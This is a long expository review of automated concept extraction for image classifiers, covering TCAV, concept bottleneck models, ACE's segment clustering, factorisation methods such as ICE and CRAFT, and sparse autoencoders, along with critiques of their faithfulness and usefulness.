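# Automated concept extraction and concept bottleneck models

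## What a concept is, and two ways to obtain one

Concept-based interpretability research explains a neural network's output in terms of properties that people have words for, such as the colour of a bird's wing or a bone spur in an x-ray. Most methods fall into two families. The first searches an already trained network for such properties. The second builds a network that must first predict the properties and then reach its answer using only those predictions. Most of this work concerns image classifiers.

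The saliency map is an older and still common kind of explanation. If a network labels a photograph "crow", the map colours each pixel by how strongly a small change in that pixel would affect the crow score. Formally, it plots the derivative ∂h(x)/∂x(a,b), where h(x) is the crow score for image x and x(a,b) is the pixel at position (a,b). If the map highlights the wing, the network might be responding to the wing's blackness, its outline or the texture of the feathers, and the map could look the same in each case. According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), people would rather ask whether a given concept mattered and which of two concepts mattered more.

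Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, add some practical complaints. Each map covers one picture, so someone who wants to know how the network treats crows in general has to inspect many maps by eye. Users also can't choose which property a map picks up. The paper also cites work in which networks with random weights produced maps similar to those of trained networks, which suggests that some maps depend more on the photograph than on what the network learned.

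### Concepts and activation space

In this literature, a concept is a property that a person can name and recognise across many inputs. "Black wings" is a concept because a person can tell whether a crow or any other bird has them. Parikh and Grauman (2011) defined what computer-vision researchers then called attributes in nearly the same way, as observable properties with human-given names, such as "striped" or "four-legged". In *Concept Embedding Analysis*, Schwalbe (2022) lists scenes, whole objects, parts of objects, materials, textures and colours as concepts, and is mainly interested in those that the network does not output. A crow classifier, for example, is trained to output "crow" but not "black wings", so whether it represents black wings internally is an open question.

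Each layer of a network turns its input into a list of numbers called activations. A layer with m neurons therefore places every photograph at a point in an m-dimensional space, called the layer's activation space. This space is usually large. For example, a convolutional layer with 14 by 14 positions and 512 channels has 100,352 dimensions. Much of concept extraction relies on the hope that a nameable property, such as having black wings, corresponds to a direction in this space, so that photographs with the property lie further along that direction than photographs without it.

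Researchers apply a post-hoc method after training, without changing the network. This suits anyone who already has a model that works well. The risk is that the network never learned the concept, so there is nothing to find.

The alternative is to build the concepts into the model. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) write such a model as f(g(x)). The concept encoder g turns the crow photograph into a short list of values, such as one for "black wings" and one for a beak shape. This list is the bottleneck, because the label predictor f predicts the species from it alone. Task accuracy measures how well f(g(x)) predicts the label, here how often it gets the species right. Concept accuracy measures how well g(x) predicts the concepts, averaged over all of them. The two can differ greatly. A model that gets 110 of 112 concepts right on a photograph has a concept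 accuracy of 98% on it, but may still predict the wrong species if the two it gets wrong are the ones that distinguish a crow from similar birds.

### TCAV: testing a trained network for a chosen concept

Many later extraction methods use techniques from Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), the post-hoc method that Kim and colleagues introduced. For the crow classifier and the concept "black wings", TCAV works as follows.

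1. Collect photographs that show black wings, and a second set of random photographs as counterexamples. The pictures need not come from the network's training data. For one class the inventors made do with 30 search-engine images per concept.
2. Run both sets through the network, record the activations at one layer, and fit a linear classifier that separates them. The result is a flat boundary in activation space, with black wings on one side.
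3. Take the vector perpendicular to that boundary, pointing towards the black-wing side, and scale it to length one. This is the concept activation vector, v.
4. For each crow photograph x, compute how the crow score changes when the activations move a tiny step along v. This is the directional derivative S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v, where f(x) now stands for the activations at the chosen layer and h for the rest of the network, from that layer to the crow score. A positive S(x) means that a little more "black wings" raises the score.
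5. Count the positives. If S(x) is positive for 42 of 50 crow photographs, the TCAV score is 42/50 = 0.84.

The score uses only the sign of S(x). A concept that slightly raises the crow score on 42 photographs gets the same 0.84 as one that dominates the decision on all 42, so the score measures how consistently a concept pushes towards the class but not how strongly.

A single score means little by itself, because step 2 yields a vector for any set of pictures, even a meaningless one. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the fitting, typically 500 times, with a new batch of random counterexamples each time. They then test statistically whether the scores differ from 0.5, which they treat as the score of a direction unrelated to the class. In a network that recognises zebras, the concept "dotted" scored high at one layer but failed this test, while "striped" passed. Some other results, on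 two widely used image networks, fitted common sense, such as the relevance of "red" to fire engines. Others exposed a bias, such as the high relevance of the concept "female" to the class "apron", although the networks had no gender labels.

TCAV's main limitation is that a person must choose the concepts and supply the pictures. Someone who doesn't suspect that the crow classifier relies on telephone wires won't collect photographs of wires. The TCAV paper listed automatic discovery as future work, and in 2019 ACE addressed the problem by clustering pieces of images into candidate concepts.

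TCAV has other weaknesses, which automatic discovery does not obviously fix. Gupta and Narayanan (2024), in *A survey on Concept-Based Approaches for Model Improvement*, point out that the vector depends on which random pictures the analyst used. They also describe a counterexample by Goyal and colleagues, in which vertical lines are always red and horizontal lines always green. A network can learn to tell the lines apart by orientation, and TCAV will still give colour a high score because the two concepts always occur together. Bird photographs contain many correlated concepts. A species with black wings often has a black tail, so a high score for one may be due to the other.

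### Attribute-based recognition before deep learning

Bottleneck models existed before they had that name. *CHOQOLATE* (2026), which proposes a way to organise the concepts in such models, traces the models to two attribute-based systems from 2009 and says that the need for concept labels on every sample constrained the early versions.

In *Attribute and Simile Classifiers for Face Verification*, Kumar, Berg and colleagues (2009) built a system to decide whether two photographs show the same person. They trained 65 classifiers for nameable traits such as "bald", "smiling" and "wearing hat", and a final classifier that compared the two photographs' scores. The final classifier also received six values describing head pose and image quality, so the system was not quite a pure bottleneck. On Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard benchmark, comparing faces through these named traits gave 83.62%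 accuracy and cut the error of the best earlier system by about 24%.

Accuracy on individual concepts ranged from 64.5% for "wavy hair" to 95.5% for "colour photo". Labels were the limiting factor. Each concept needed at least 1,000 examples, and the team spent a month and just under $5,000 collecting over 125,000 confirmed labels through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs.

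In the same paper, Kumar and colleagues reasoned that many cues to a person's identity have no concise description, so they built a second set of classifiers for how much parts of a face resemble those of 60 reference people. These reached 84.14%, which was higher than the attribute classifiers' result, but by much less than the variation between test rounds. Combining both sets gave 85.29%, a modest gain that one would expect if the 65 named attributes left something out.

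Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009), in *Learning to Detect Unseen Object Classes by Between-Class Attribute Transfer*, used attributes to recognise animals for which the system had no training images. Once a system can detect attributes such as stripes and hooves, it can recognise a new animal from a person's description of its attributes. Their dataset holds 30,475 images of 50 kinds of animal, with 85 attribute values for each kind (ISTA, *A dataset for Attribute Based Classification*). Assigning the values to each kind rather than each image reduces the labelling needed.

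End-to-end networks, which go straight from pixels to label, soon became more accurate than both systems. Koh and colleagues say this led to a "perceived tradeoff" between accuracy and interpretability through concepts. The networks' higher accuracy is weak evidence for a tradeoff. Kumar's attribute classifiers relied on hand-designed measurements such as edge strengths and colour values. The networks that beat such systems dropped both the named concepts and the hand-designed measurements, so the comparison does not show which change improved accuracy.

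The belief also has a version that does not depend on history. If two sparrow species share every value on the list of concepts, no predictor that sees only correct values from the list can tell them apart. In *What's in the Bottle?*, a survey of more than 100 bottleneck papers, Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) state the formal condition that the label must be independent of the image given the concepts. If the concept set does not meet this condition, accuracy has to drop. Whether concept sets meet it in practice is an empirical question, which researchers have mostly tried to answer using one collection of bird photographs.

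### The CUB dataset

Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011, or CUB, contains 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Wah, Branson and colleagues describe it in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*. They took the photographs from Flickr and the attributes from an online tool for identifying birds. Mechanical Turk workers labelled every image with 312 yes-or-no attributes, which are divided into 28 groups (belly colour, for example, has 15 options). Wah and colleagues warn that attribute labels contain more error and more personal judgement than species labels do.

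In their first classification results, a simple classifier using colour and texture statistics named the right species 17.3% of the time when it was given the locations of the bird's parts, and 10.3% when it had to find them itself. By 2020, the ordinary end-to-end network that Koh and colleagues trained for comparison reached about 82.5%. None of these systems used attributes, so the gap shows how much accuracy hand-designed measurements could lose even without concepts. The later figure and others like it call for some caution. Caltech warns that CUB shares images with ImageNet, on which many networks are first trained, so a network may already have been trained on some of the test images.

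Koh and colleagues also set a pattern for how to use the attributes. They use 112 of them and reduce noise by majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows in the data have black wings, every crow gets the label "black wings", even one whose wings are hidden behind a branch. With these class-level concept labels, a model could recognise the crow by its beak, fill in the attributes that crows usually have, and achieve perfect concept accuracy without detecting a wing.

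### Three meanings of "interpretability"

In the example of the crow behind the branch, a concept fails to match its name. Such a match is only one of the things people mean when they call a model interpretable. Researchers usually check it in a bottleneck model by measuring concept accuracy. TCAV needs a different check, so Kim and colleagues sorted images by how closely their activations aligned with a concept's direction. When they sorted pictures of stripes by the concept "CEO", the top three were pinstripes. This is somewhat reassuring, but it also shows that the direction had picked up what executives wear in photographs, which is not what the word means.

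Another meaning is that the explanation matches the model's computation, which researchers call faithfulness. A correct name does not guarantee faithfulness. Lee, Lanza and Wermter note in *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (2023) that a classifier trained to read a concept from a network's activations may find a correlation that the network never uses. Kim and colleagues tested whether TCAV is faithful using pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written across them. They trained four networks, varying how often the captions were wrong, and then removed the captions to find out what each network had relied on. Accuracy on cabs stayed high, so the networks had used the picture, and TCAV gave the picture concept a high score. For cucumbers, the networks relied more on the picture when the captions were less reliable, and the TCAV scores changed accordingly. This is good evidence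 for a simple case, in which the experimenters could vary two concepts separately, but it does not resolve the example of the red and green lines.

An explanation can also be faithful but useless. The label predictor that Koh and colleagues trained on CUB is a single linear layer with 22,400 weights, one for each pairing of 112 concepts with 200 species. The weights describe the step from concepts to species exactly, but there are too many for a birdwatcher to read. The only way to find out whether an explanation helps people is to test it on them. Kim and colleagues showed saliency maps to 50 Mechanical Turk workers and asked whether the caption or the picture had mattered more to a network. The workers were right 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and they were very confident about as often when wrong as when right.

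No group in that experiment read TCAV scores, so the results are evidence against the maps but not for TCAV. The paper's evidence that TCAV helps people comes from one physician, who looked at TCAV scores for a model that grades diabetic eye disease. A sign of more advanced disease had scored high for the mild grade, and the model often mistook mild cases for moderate ones. She said she would like to tell the model to give that sign less weight.

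## ACE: finding concepts by clustering image segments

TCAV can only test a concept that someone has thought of and collected pictures for. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues introduced Automated Concept-based Explanation (ACE) in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (2019) to find concepts in photographs of the class under study. ACE cuts the photographs into segments, groups the segments that produce similar activations, and treats each group as a candidate concept for TCAV to score.

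ACE outputs a ranked list of unnamed groups of image patches. A person has to look at the patches in each group and decide what they show, such as tyres. A group therefore counts as a concept only if people can recognise what its patches have in common.

### Three requirements

Ghorbani and colleagues think "concept" is hard to define precisely, so they list three properties that a concept-based explanation should have. They don't claim the list is complete.

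- Meaningfulness: an example of the concept means something on its own, and different people give it similar meanings. A single pixel fails this requirement, while a patch showing a tyre meets it.
- Coherency: examples of one concept look like each other and unlike examples of other concepts.
- Importance: the concept must be present for the network to predict the class correctly.

Meaningfulness and coherency depend on how people see the patches, so one can check them without running the network on anything new. Importance depends on what the network uses to make its predictions. Ghorbani and colleagues illustrate importance by saying that the object in the picture is necessary and the background colour is not. That is true of what makes a photograph a picture of a police van, but it may not be true of what a network relies on. If a network recognised police vans by the road beneath them,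 the road would be important.

TCAV also doesn't measure necessity, because a network's output might change when its activations are shifted slightly in a concept's direction, even if the network could still predict accurately without the concept. Testing importance as the paper defines it required separate experiments.

### From 50 photographs of police vans to a ranked list

Ghorbani and colleagues studied Inception-V3, a widely used image classifier trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. They ran ACE on 100 of these classes, including "police van", using 50 training photographs for each.

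ACE starts by dividing each photograph into superpixels, which are patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. It uses the SLIC algorithm, which spreads centres evenly over the image and assigns each pixel to the nearby centre that best matches its colour and position. SLIC then moves each centre to the average of its pixels and repeats both steps until the patches barely change. The algorithm is fast, needs no training, and lets the user choose roughly how many patches to produce.

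ACE runs SLIC three times on each photograph, with targets of 15, 50 and 80 patches, to capture whole objects, parts of objects and textures. One of 15 patches might cover the side of a van, while one of 80 might cover a tyre or a bit of asphalt. Neural networks that assign every pixel to a meaningful category would draw cleaner boundaries, but Ghorbani and colleagues rejected them because they take more computation and most can't work at several resolutions. Because SLIC uses only colour and position, it may group a black tyre in deep shadow with the road.

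The three runs produce about 145 patches per photograph, or 7,250 for the class. ACE resizes each patch to Inception-V3's input size and records the network's activations at mixed_8, a late layer. According to the main text, the resizing ignores the patch's proportions, while the appendix describes filling the leftover area with grey. Earlier layers were better at matching colours and textures, later ones were better at matching objects, and mixed_8 gave the best compromise.

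ACE then measures how similar two patches are by the straight-line distance between their activations. This relies on an earlier finding that such distances in the late layers of large image networks agree well with human judgements of similarity.

ACE then groups the patches using k-means clustering, which places a fixed number of centres in activation space, assigns each patch to the nearest one and adjusts the centres until the groups are stable. Ghorbani and colleagues used 25 centres. They also tried other algorithms, including one that typically produced 30 to 70 clusters and needed further merging, but k-means worked best. ACE keeps the 40 patches closest to the centre of each cluster, which leaves at most 1,000 of the 7,250 patches, or less than 14%.

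ACE also discards whole clusters that are rare or small. A cluster stays if it meets any one of these conditions:

- its patches come from more than half of the 50 photographs;
- they come from more than a quarter of the photographs, and there are more than 50 of them;
- there are more than 100 of them.

The paper describes trimming each cluster to 40 patches before it describes these rules. But a cluster of 40 could never meet a rule that requires more than 50 or 100 patches, so the counts presumably refer to the clusters before trimming.

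In the police van class, asphalt appears in almost every photograph, so ACE keeps the asphalt cluster. Patches of grass may also resemble each other closely, but ACE discards them if they all come from one photograph. These rules select what is common in photographs of police vans, which may differ from what the network uses. If a feature visible in only five of the 50 photographs decided the prediction for those five, ACE would probably discard it before TCAV could score it.

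TCAV then scores each surviving cluster, using its patches as the concept's example pictures. It needs only 10 to 20 examples, so 40 is plenty. For police vans, the tyre and the police logo came out as important, but the asphalt did not, even though it appeared in nearly every photograph. The scores therefore reflect more than how common a patch is.

### What people see in the clusters

To test coherency, Ghorbani and colleagues showed 30 people sets of six images and asked which one didn't belong. Fifteen questions used ACE's concepts and fifteen used concepts that people had labelled by hand. Participants answered correctly 99% of the time for ACE's concepts and 97% of the time for the hand-labelled ones, compared with the 17% expected from guessing. ACE's concepts were therefore about as easy to recognise as the hand-labelled ones. The test can't show that they were better, because the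 difference is only 0.3 of a question per person and both scores are close to the maximum.

A further test measured whether 30 participants found the concepts meaningful. They compared four patches from one concept with four random patches from the same class, and picked the concept as the more meaningful set 95.6% of the time. They then described it in one word. On average, about 56% used the most common word or a synonym, and 77% of the answers were one of the two most common words.

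The naming result is hard to interpret. For one set of patches, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head". This counts as disagreement, although all 27 may have noticed much the same thing. Still, someone studying what the network responds to would want to know whether it needs a face or a whole person, and the patches didn't show which.

All of these results are about the clusters. Participants judged only whether the patches belonged together, and they could have done so without knowing that a network was involved. The clusters came from Inception-V3's activations, but that tells us fairly little about how it recognises police vans. Ghorbani and colleagues use the network as a substitute for a human judge of similarity, and other image networks would probably also group tyres together. The clusters show that the activations at mixed_8 contain enough information to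 tell tyres from windows, but not that the network uses it.

A later and larger study reported less favorable results for ACE. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili, 2023) compared ACE with six classifiers that compare parts of a new image with stored parts of training images. The study used a smaller network, ResNet-18, on the CUB birds, car models, and seven groups of cats, dogs and their wild relatives. Mechanical Turk workers found 53.25% of ACE's patches acceptable, compared with 95.18% for the best method. They judged two patches from the same ACE concept to be similar 30.56% of the time, the lowest rate of the seven methods, although the highest was only 42.98%.

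The first of these figures is partly unfair to ACE. Davoodi and colleagues asked whether a patch showed an identifying part of the animal or car. A patch of background would fail that test even if the network relied on the background, and ACE is supposed to reveal that kind of reliance.

The similarity figure is harder to dismiss. One possible explanation is that the intruder test is easier, since people can spot the odd image out even when the other five are only loosely alike. Patches from closely related birds or car models may also be harder to group than patches from ImageNet's more varied classes. The 99% comes from 15 questions about one network, so there is little reason to expect it elsewhere.

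### Adding, removing and stitching concepts

Testing whether the network uses the concepts requires changing the image and checking whether the prediction changes. Ghorbani and colleagues took 1,000 new photographs from the same 100 classes, cut them up in the same way and assigned each patch to the concept whose examples it most resembled. They then removed concepts from the photographs, starting with the one with the highest TCAV score. In a second test, they started with an empty image and added concepts in the same order.

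Removing the top five concepts caused the network to misclassify more than 80% of the photographs it had got right. Adding only the top five brought it "within 80% of the original accuracy", which presumably means at least 80% of that accuracy. For comparison, the paper plots the results of adding and removing concepts in random order and in reverse order of importance.

This is evidence about the model, but it doesn't account for the size of the patches. If the top-ranked concepts tend to cover more of the picture, removing them would lower accuracy more, whatever they showed. In *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)*, Vielhaben, Blüecher and Strodthoff (2023) reran the removal test on ten ImageNet classes with a different network, ResNet50, and plotted accuracy against the fraction of pixels deleted. They filled the deleted areas with plausible image content to make the pictures look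 more natural. Accuracy fell more steeply for the concepts found by their own method than for ACE's, which suggests that ACE's concepts correspond less closely to what the network uses.

The comparison favours their method in one respect, because their method ranks the concepts separately for each photograph, whereas ACE has a single ranking for the whole class. Some of the difference may therefore come from the order of removal and not from the concepts. Vielhaben and colleagues also point out that removing a "concept" that covered the entire object would produce the steepest fall, even though such a concept would explain no more than a saliency map does.

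Ghorbani and colleagues also tested whether Inception-V3 could recognize a class from its concepts without their usual arrangement. For each class, they made 100 images by placing patches from the four most important concepts at random positions on a blank background. The model classified more than 80% of these images correctly in 20 classes, and more than 40% in over half of the classes. These results are far above chance, which is 0.1% with 1,000 classes, not 0.001% as the paper states.

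The network can recognize some classes even when the parts are in the wrong places. Zebra skin or the pattern of a king snake was apparently enough to identify the animal. Ghorbani and colleagues connect this with earlier findings that image networks rely heavily on texture and can classify images surprisingly well from small local patches.

The result is less clear for concepts made of large patches. When SLIC divides a photograph into only 15 pieces, one piece may contain most of a fish, and a network that recognises the fish in a stitched image could be using the arrangement of its fins. In the classes where the network recognised at most 40% of the stitched images, it isn't clear whether it failed because the original arrangement was lost or because the images left out a concept outside the top four.

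The paper's best-known finding is that the most important concept for the class "basketball" was the players' jerseys rather than the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues found jerseys in 48 of the 50 training photographs they inspected, so a network could do well in training by learning to detect jerseys. Inception-V3 also classified images stitched together from only jersey patches as "basketball".

The stitching result is good evidence that the network uses the jerseys, because it doesn't depend on TCAV. The claim that jerseys matter more than the ball is weaker because it rests on TCAV scores, which don't measure the strength of a concept's effect. Deleting only the ball and, separately, only the jerseys from the same photographs would compare them more directly. The same caution applies to carousels, where the lights scored higher than the seats.

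Still, this is the sort of discovery that ACE was meant to make, since few people would have thought of testing for jerseys.

### Duplicates and missing concepts

Ghorbani and colleagues report that ACE sometimes returns meaningless or incoherent groups. They attribute this to errors in segmentation, clustering or the similarity measure, or to the network's measure of similarity, which may not match people's. No such group reached the top five in any of the 100 classes. This is reassuring for someone who reads only the top of the list, but it depends on the researchers' own judgement of which groups were coherent.

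ACE may also return the same concept several times. In one class it found wavy, calm and shiny ocean surfaces as three separate concepts, all with similarly high scores. Ghorbani and colleagues do not determine whether the network represents these surfaces differently. The fixed number of clusters may also be a cause, because k-means with 25 centres returns 25 groups even if the photographs contain fewer distinct things, so it will split some concepts in a class with less variety. They suggest adjusting the settings for each class, since natural scenes may contain fewer concepts than city scenes.

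Duplicates also appear across classes, because ACE analyses one class at a time. Huang, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *ConceptExplainer*, used ACE to build a browsing tool for non-experts and found that the number of concepts grows in proportion to the number of classes. For example, their network had learned "white fur" once for white wolves and again for Samoyed dogs. They added another round of clustering to group such concepts. Huang and colleagues also describe an earlier tool, ConceptExtract. Some of the patches in ACE's groups make no sense to people, so a user cleans up the groups by hand, which brings back some of the labour ACE was supposed to save.

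ACE can only find concepts that are patches of pixels, which seems to be its hardest limitation to fix. Ghorbani and colleagues acknowledge that it may not be able to find more abstract concepts, but some simple visual ones are difficult too. ACE resizes patches, and it grouped two car windows together although one was twice as big as the other. This is desirable for windows, but resizing removes most of the information about width, which a doctor needs when checking a knee x-ray for a narrow joint space. Thin objects are also a problem. A crow classifier might rely on telephone wires, but SLIC would probably merge a wire a few pixels wide into the surrounding patches of sky.

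### Segments the network never chose

Later researchers have mostly objected to how ACE cuts out the patches and feeds them to the network. Vielhaben and colleagues note that the segmentation doesn't depend on the model, so the patches may not correspond to anything the network treats as a unit. SLIC would cut a photograph of a police van in the same places whether the network relied on the lettering or the general shape. If the network responds to how the lights sit on the roof, and SLIC puts the lights and the roof in different patches, clustering can't recover the combination.

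They also object that a resized patch surrounded by grey is unlike anything in the network's training data. Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, add that the fill colour is often not neutral, so it can affect the prediction. A tyre on a grey square may produce rather different activations from the same tyre on a van.

Padding can affect the scores as well as the clusters. TCAV obtains its concept vector from the padded patches but applies it to the activations of whole photographs. If the random counterexamples are also whole photographs, the linear classifier can separate the two sets partly by the presence of padding. The resulting vector would then point partly towards "grey border" and partly towards "tyre". The experiments that alter the image avoid this problem but have a similar one, since a photograph with pieces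 missing is also unnatural. Vielhaben and colleagues left out the test of adding concepts for this reason.

Grobrügge and colleagues replace both steps. They cut the images with Segment Anything, a large pretrained segmentation network that follows the outlines of objects much more closely than superpixels. They also avoid most of the padding by passing a mask through the network being explained along with the image, so that each layer ignores activations that come only from the hidden area. They report that people understood the resulting concepts better than those of earlier methods, and that the importance scores were more faithful to the model. This solves much of the problem of unnatural inputs, but the other objection remains because Segment Anything also segments the images without using the network being explained.

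Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) raise two further objections in *CRAFT*. K-means puts each patch into exactly one cluster, so a patch showing blue lettering on a white door must count as either lettering or door. They also worry about how much information ACE loses by removing outliers. With the ACE paper's settings, it discards at least 86% of the patches, and it has no measure of how much of the network's behaviour the rest account for. CRAFT and several other successors factorise the network's activations instead of using segments.

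The choice of method might affect which concepts are found. For the police van class, Vielhaben and colleagues' method found concepts that they interpreted as windows, livery, blue lights, buildings and tyres, with windows and livery contributing most. Livery and tyres agree fairly well with ACE's logo and tyre, but ACE's result came from Inception-V3 and theirs from a ResNet50, so the remaining differences could be due to the networks rather than the methods.

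### Later tests of faithfulness, stability and usefulness

*FACE* (2025), which introduces a factorisation method of the same name, includes ACE in a comparison on ResNet-34 that uses two scores. The insertion score measures how quickly accuracy recovers as the most important concepts are added back, and the deletion score measures how much accuracy falls as they are removed. Higher is better for both. ICE, in the table, is an earlier factorisation method.

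| Method | ImageNet insertion | ImageNet deletion | COCO insertion | COCO deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 0.691 | 0.510 | 0.502 | 0.577 |
| ICE | 0.908 | 0.484 | 0.883 | 0.632 |
| CRAFT | 0.932 | 0.752 | 0.861 | 0.691 |
| FACE | 0.969 | 0.891 | 0.971 | 0.894 |

ACE comes last in three of the four columns, and by a wide margin for insertion. On ImageNet deletion it does slightly better than ICE, although the accompanying text describes ACE as substantially worse than the factorisation methods in general. The insertion and deletion scores suit methods that can rebuild a network's activations from a list of concepts. ACE's clusters cannot be used this way, so its scores must come from some substitute procedure and are less comparable with the others than their three decimal places suggest.

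None of these tests checks stability, meaning whether ACE would return the same concepts from another 50 photographs or another random start of k-means. It might not, because each step has its own settings and depends on the output of the previous step. *Evaluating the Stability of Semantic Concept Representations in CNNs for Robust Explainability* (2023) studies this question for concept vectors, but it used ICE to find the concepts, partly because ICE has fewer settings and doesn't need segmentation and clustering as intermediate steps. These are common criticisms of ACE, but the paper didn't measure ACE's stability.

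Fel and colleagues tested whether ACE helps people predict what a network will do. Participants studied images with the network's answers and an explanation, then guessed its answers on new images. The utility score is their accuracy divided by that of people who received no explanation, so a score above 1 means the explanation helped.

For a classifier that distinguishes huskies from wolves, ACE scored 1.15, a real benefit, but the saliency method Grad-CAM scored 1.34. On a task with leaves that untrained people find hard to tell apart, ACE scored 1.05, level with the weakest of the six saliency methods. Fel and colleagues ran the test to evaluate CRAFT, which beat ACE on every task, but they had no obvious stake in whether ACE beat the saliency maps.

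The last task involved a network that confuses red foxes with kit foxes. ACE scored 0.78, the lowest of all the methods. Its users predicted the network's answer correctly about 47% of the time, compared with about 60% for people given no explanation. No method beat the unaided group, so the task may have been too hard, but most of the saliency maps lowered accuracy much less than ACE did.

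## Finding concepts by factorising a network's activations

ACE's clustering allows only one concept per patch. *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (Zhang, Madumal and colleagues, 2020) replaced the clustering with matrix factorisation, which allows a patch to contain several concepts in different amounts. The method, ICE, is invertible because it can turn these amounts back into activations. Users can then feed the rebuilt activations to the rest of the network and check whether it still makes the same prediction.

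### The common form

We run many image crops through a network and record one layer's activations in a matrix A, with a row for each crop and a column for each neuron. A factorisation approximates A as the product UV. Each row of V is a concept direction in activation space, and each row of U lists how much of each concept one crop contains. The user picks the number of concepts, often 25, which is far smaller than the number of crops or neurons.

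Here is an invented example with three crops of police vans and a layer of three neurons.

| Crop | Activations (row of A) | Amount of "lettering" | Amount of "door" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lettering alone | 2, 0, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Plain door | 0, 3, 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Lettering on a door | 2, 3, 2 | 1 | 1 |

The last two columns are U, and V has the rows (2, 0, 1) for lettering and (0, 3, 1) for door. Adding the two directions gives (2, 3, 2), which is exactly the third crop, the lettered door. K-means with two clusters can't reproduce this crop exactly. Its best grouping puts the lettered door with the plain door, and the centre of that cluster is (1, 3, 1.5), the door direction plus half the lettering direction. The total squared error is 2.5.

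Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, show that the main extraction methods all minimise the same squared error, ‖A − UV‖², and differ only in the constraints they place on U and V. They also compared three of them on ten ImageNet classes. These are their results for the network ResNet50:

| Method | Constraint | Reconstruction error | Sparsity | Instability |
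|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-means (ACE) | Each row of U is a single 1 and otherwise zeros | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.08 |
| Principal components | The rows of V are perpendicular and have length one | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| Non-negative factorisation (ICE, CRAFT) | U and V contain no negative numbers | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.14 |
| Sparse autoencoder | A neural network computes U from A, with at most K non-zero entries per row | – | – | – |

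Sparsity here seems to be the share of zeros in U. Instability measures how much the concept directions change when the method runs on different subsets of the images.

Principal components give the lowest reconstruction error for a given number of concepts, but the directions can be hard to interpret. In the police van example, they would be roughly (0.41, 0.79, 0.47) and (0.81, −0.55, 0.22). The first mixes lettering with door, and the second means something like "more lettering, less door". The method can't return lettering and door themselves because their directions aren't perpendicular. Non-negative factorisation can only add concepts, so it tends to find parts of things, and its reconstruction error is only slightly higher.

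K-means was the most stable of the three methods. This is weak evidence in ACE's favour, but each subset contained 1,000 images, whereas ACE uses 50 photographs and adds a segmentation step.

We can't tell from a low reconstruction error which concepts are right. If we drop the first crop from the example, "lettering" and "door" still rebuild the other two exactly, but so do "plain door" and "lettered door", and neither pair needs a negative number. *FACE* cites a more general result by Locatello and colleagues, that nobody can recover meaningful factors from unlabelled data without further assumptions.

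### Sparse autoencoders and the stability of their concepts

Non-negative factorisation has to solve a small optimisation problem to find the concept amounts in each new image, whereas a sparse autoencoder learns to compute them in one pass. For activations a, the amount of concept i is max(0, wᵢ · a + bᵢ), where training sets the weights wᵢ and the constant bᵢ. The autoencoder then multiplies each concept direction by its amount and adds the results to a constant vector. Training reduces the difference between this sum and the original activations. It also either penalises large amounts or caps how many can be non-zero, so that each input uses only a few directions.

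The list of directions, or dictionary, can have more entries than the layer has neurons. This is useful if networks represent more concepts than they have neurons, as many researchers suspect. But a longer dictionary also offers more ways to rebuild the same activations, and since training starts from random weights, two runs may well find different concepts.

There is little evidence on whether this happens in vision models. Fel, Boutin and colleagues left sparse autoencoders out of their stability comparison. In *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on a ResNet-50 with three random seeds, each with its own sample of images. The error in the network's predictions, as a fraction of its theoretical maximum, had a standard deviation of at most 0.002 across seeds. This is evidence that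 reconstruction quality is consistent, but different dictionaries can reconstruct equally well, as the two pairs of van concepts illustrate. These autoencoders were also small, with 5 to 50 directions for 2,048 neurons. A more direct test would match the directions from separate runs and measure the angles between them, much as Fel, Boutin and colleagues did for the other methods.

### CRAFT

CRAFT is probably the most fully developed of the non-negative methods. Fel and colleagues start with images that the network assigns to a class, including those it misclassifies, because leaving these out could hide biases that a user wants to find. They crop the images and enlarge the crops to the network's input size. Modern networks are often trained on crops, so these should resemble the training data more than ACE's patches surrounded by grey do. CRAFT averages the activations over all positions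 in each crop, factorises them, and shows each concept using the crops where it is strongest. For the class "chain saw", the concepts looked like the engine, the blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk.

Fel and colleagues argue that averaging over positions is an advantage over ICE, which they say would treat grass at the top of a picture and grass at the bottom as two concepts. This may be mistaken, because Kůr and colleagues describe ICE as using a single set of concept directions for all positions.

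CRAFT adds three things to the factorisation.

Layers near a network's output tend to merge everything that belongs to a class, so one direction may blend several concepts. When a concept is hard to understand, CRAFT recursively splits it into sub-concepts. It takes the 10% of crops where the concept is strongest and factorises their activations at an earlier layer.

**Sobol importance.** CRAFT multiplies each concept's amount by a random number between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations and records the class score Y. After many repetitions, it computes the total Sobol index of concept i:

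Sᵢ = E[Var(Y | all other multipliers)] / Var(Y)

Concept i's Sobol index is the variance that remains on average when only that concept's multiplier can change, as a share of the total variance. If lettering adds 3 to the network's score and door adds 1, the variances are in the ratio 9 to 1, so the indices are 0.9 and 0.1. Both concepts would get the same TCAV score, because both always raise the network's score. But the Sobol index has no sign, so door's index would still be 0.1 if it lowered the score by 1. On more than 100,000 images, ranking concepts by Sobol index predicted the effect of adding or removing them better than ranking them by TCAV score.

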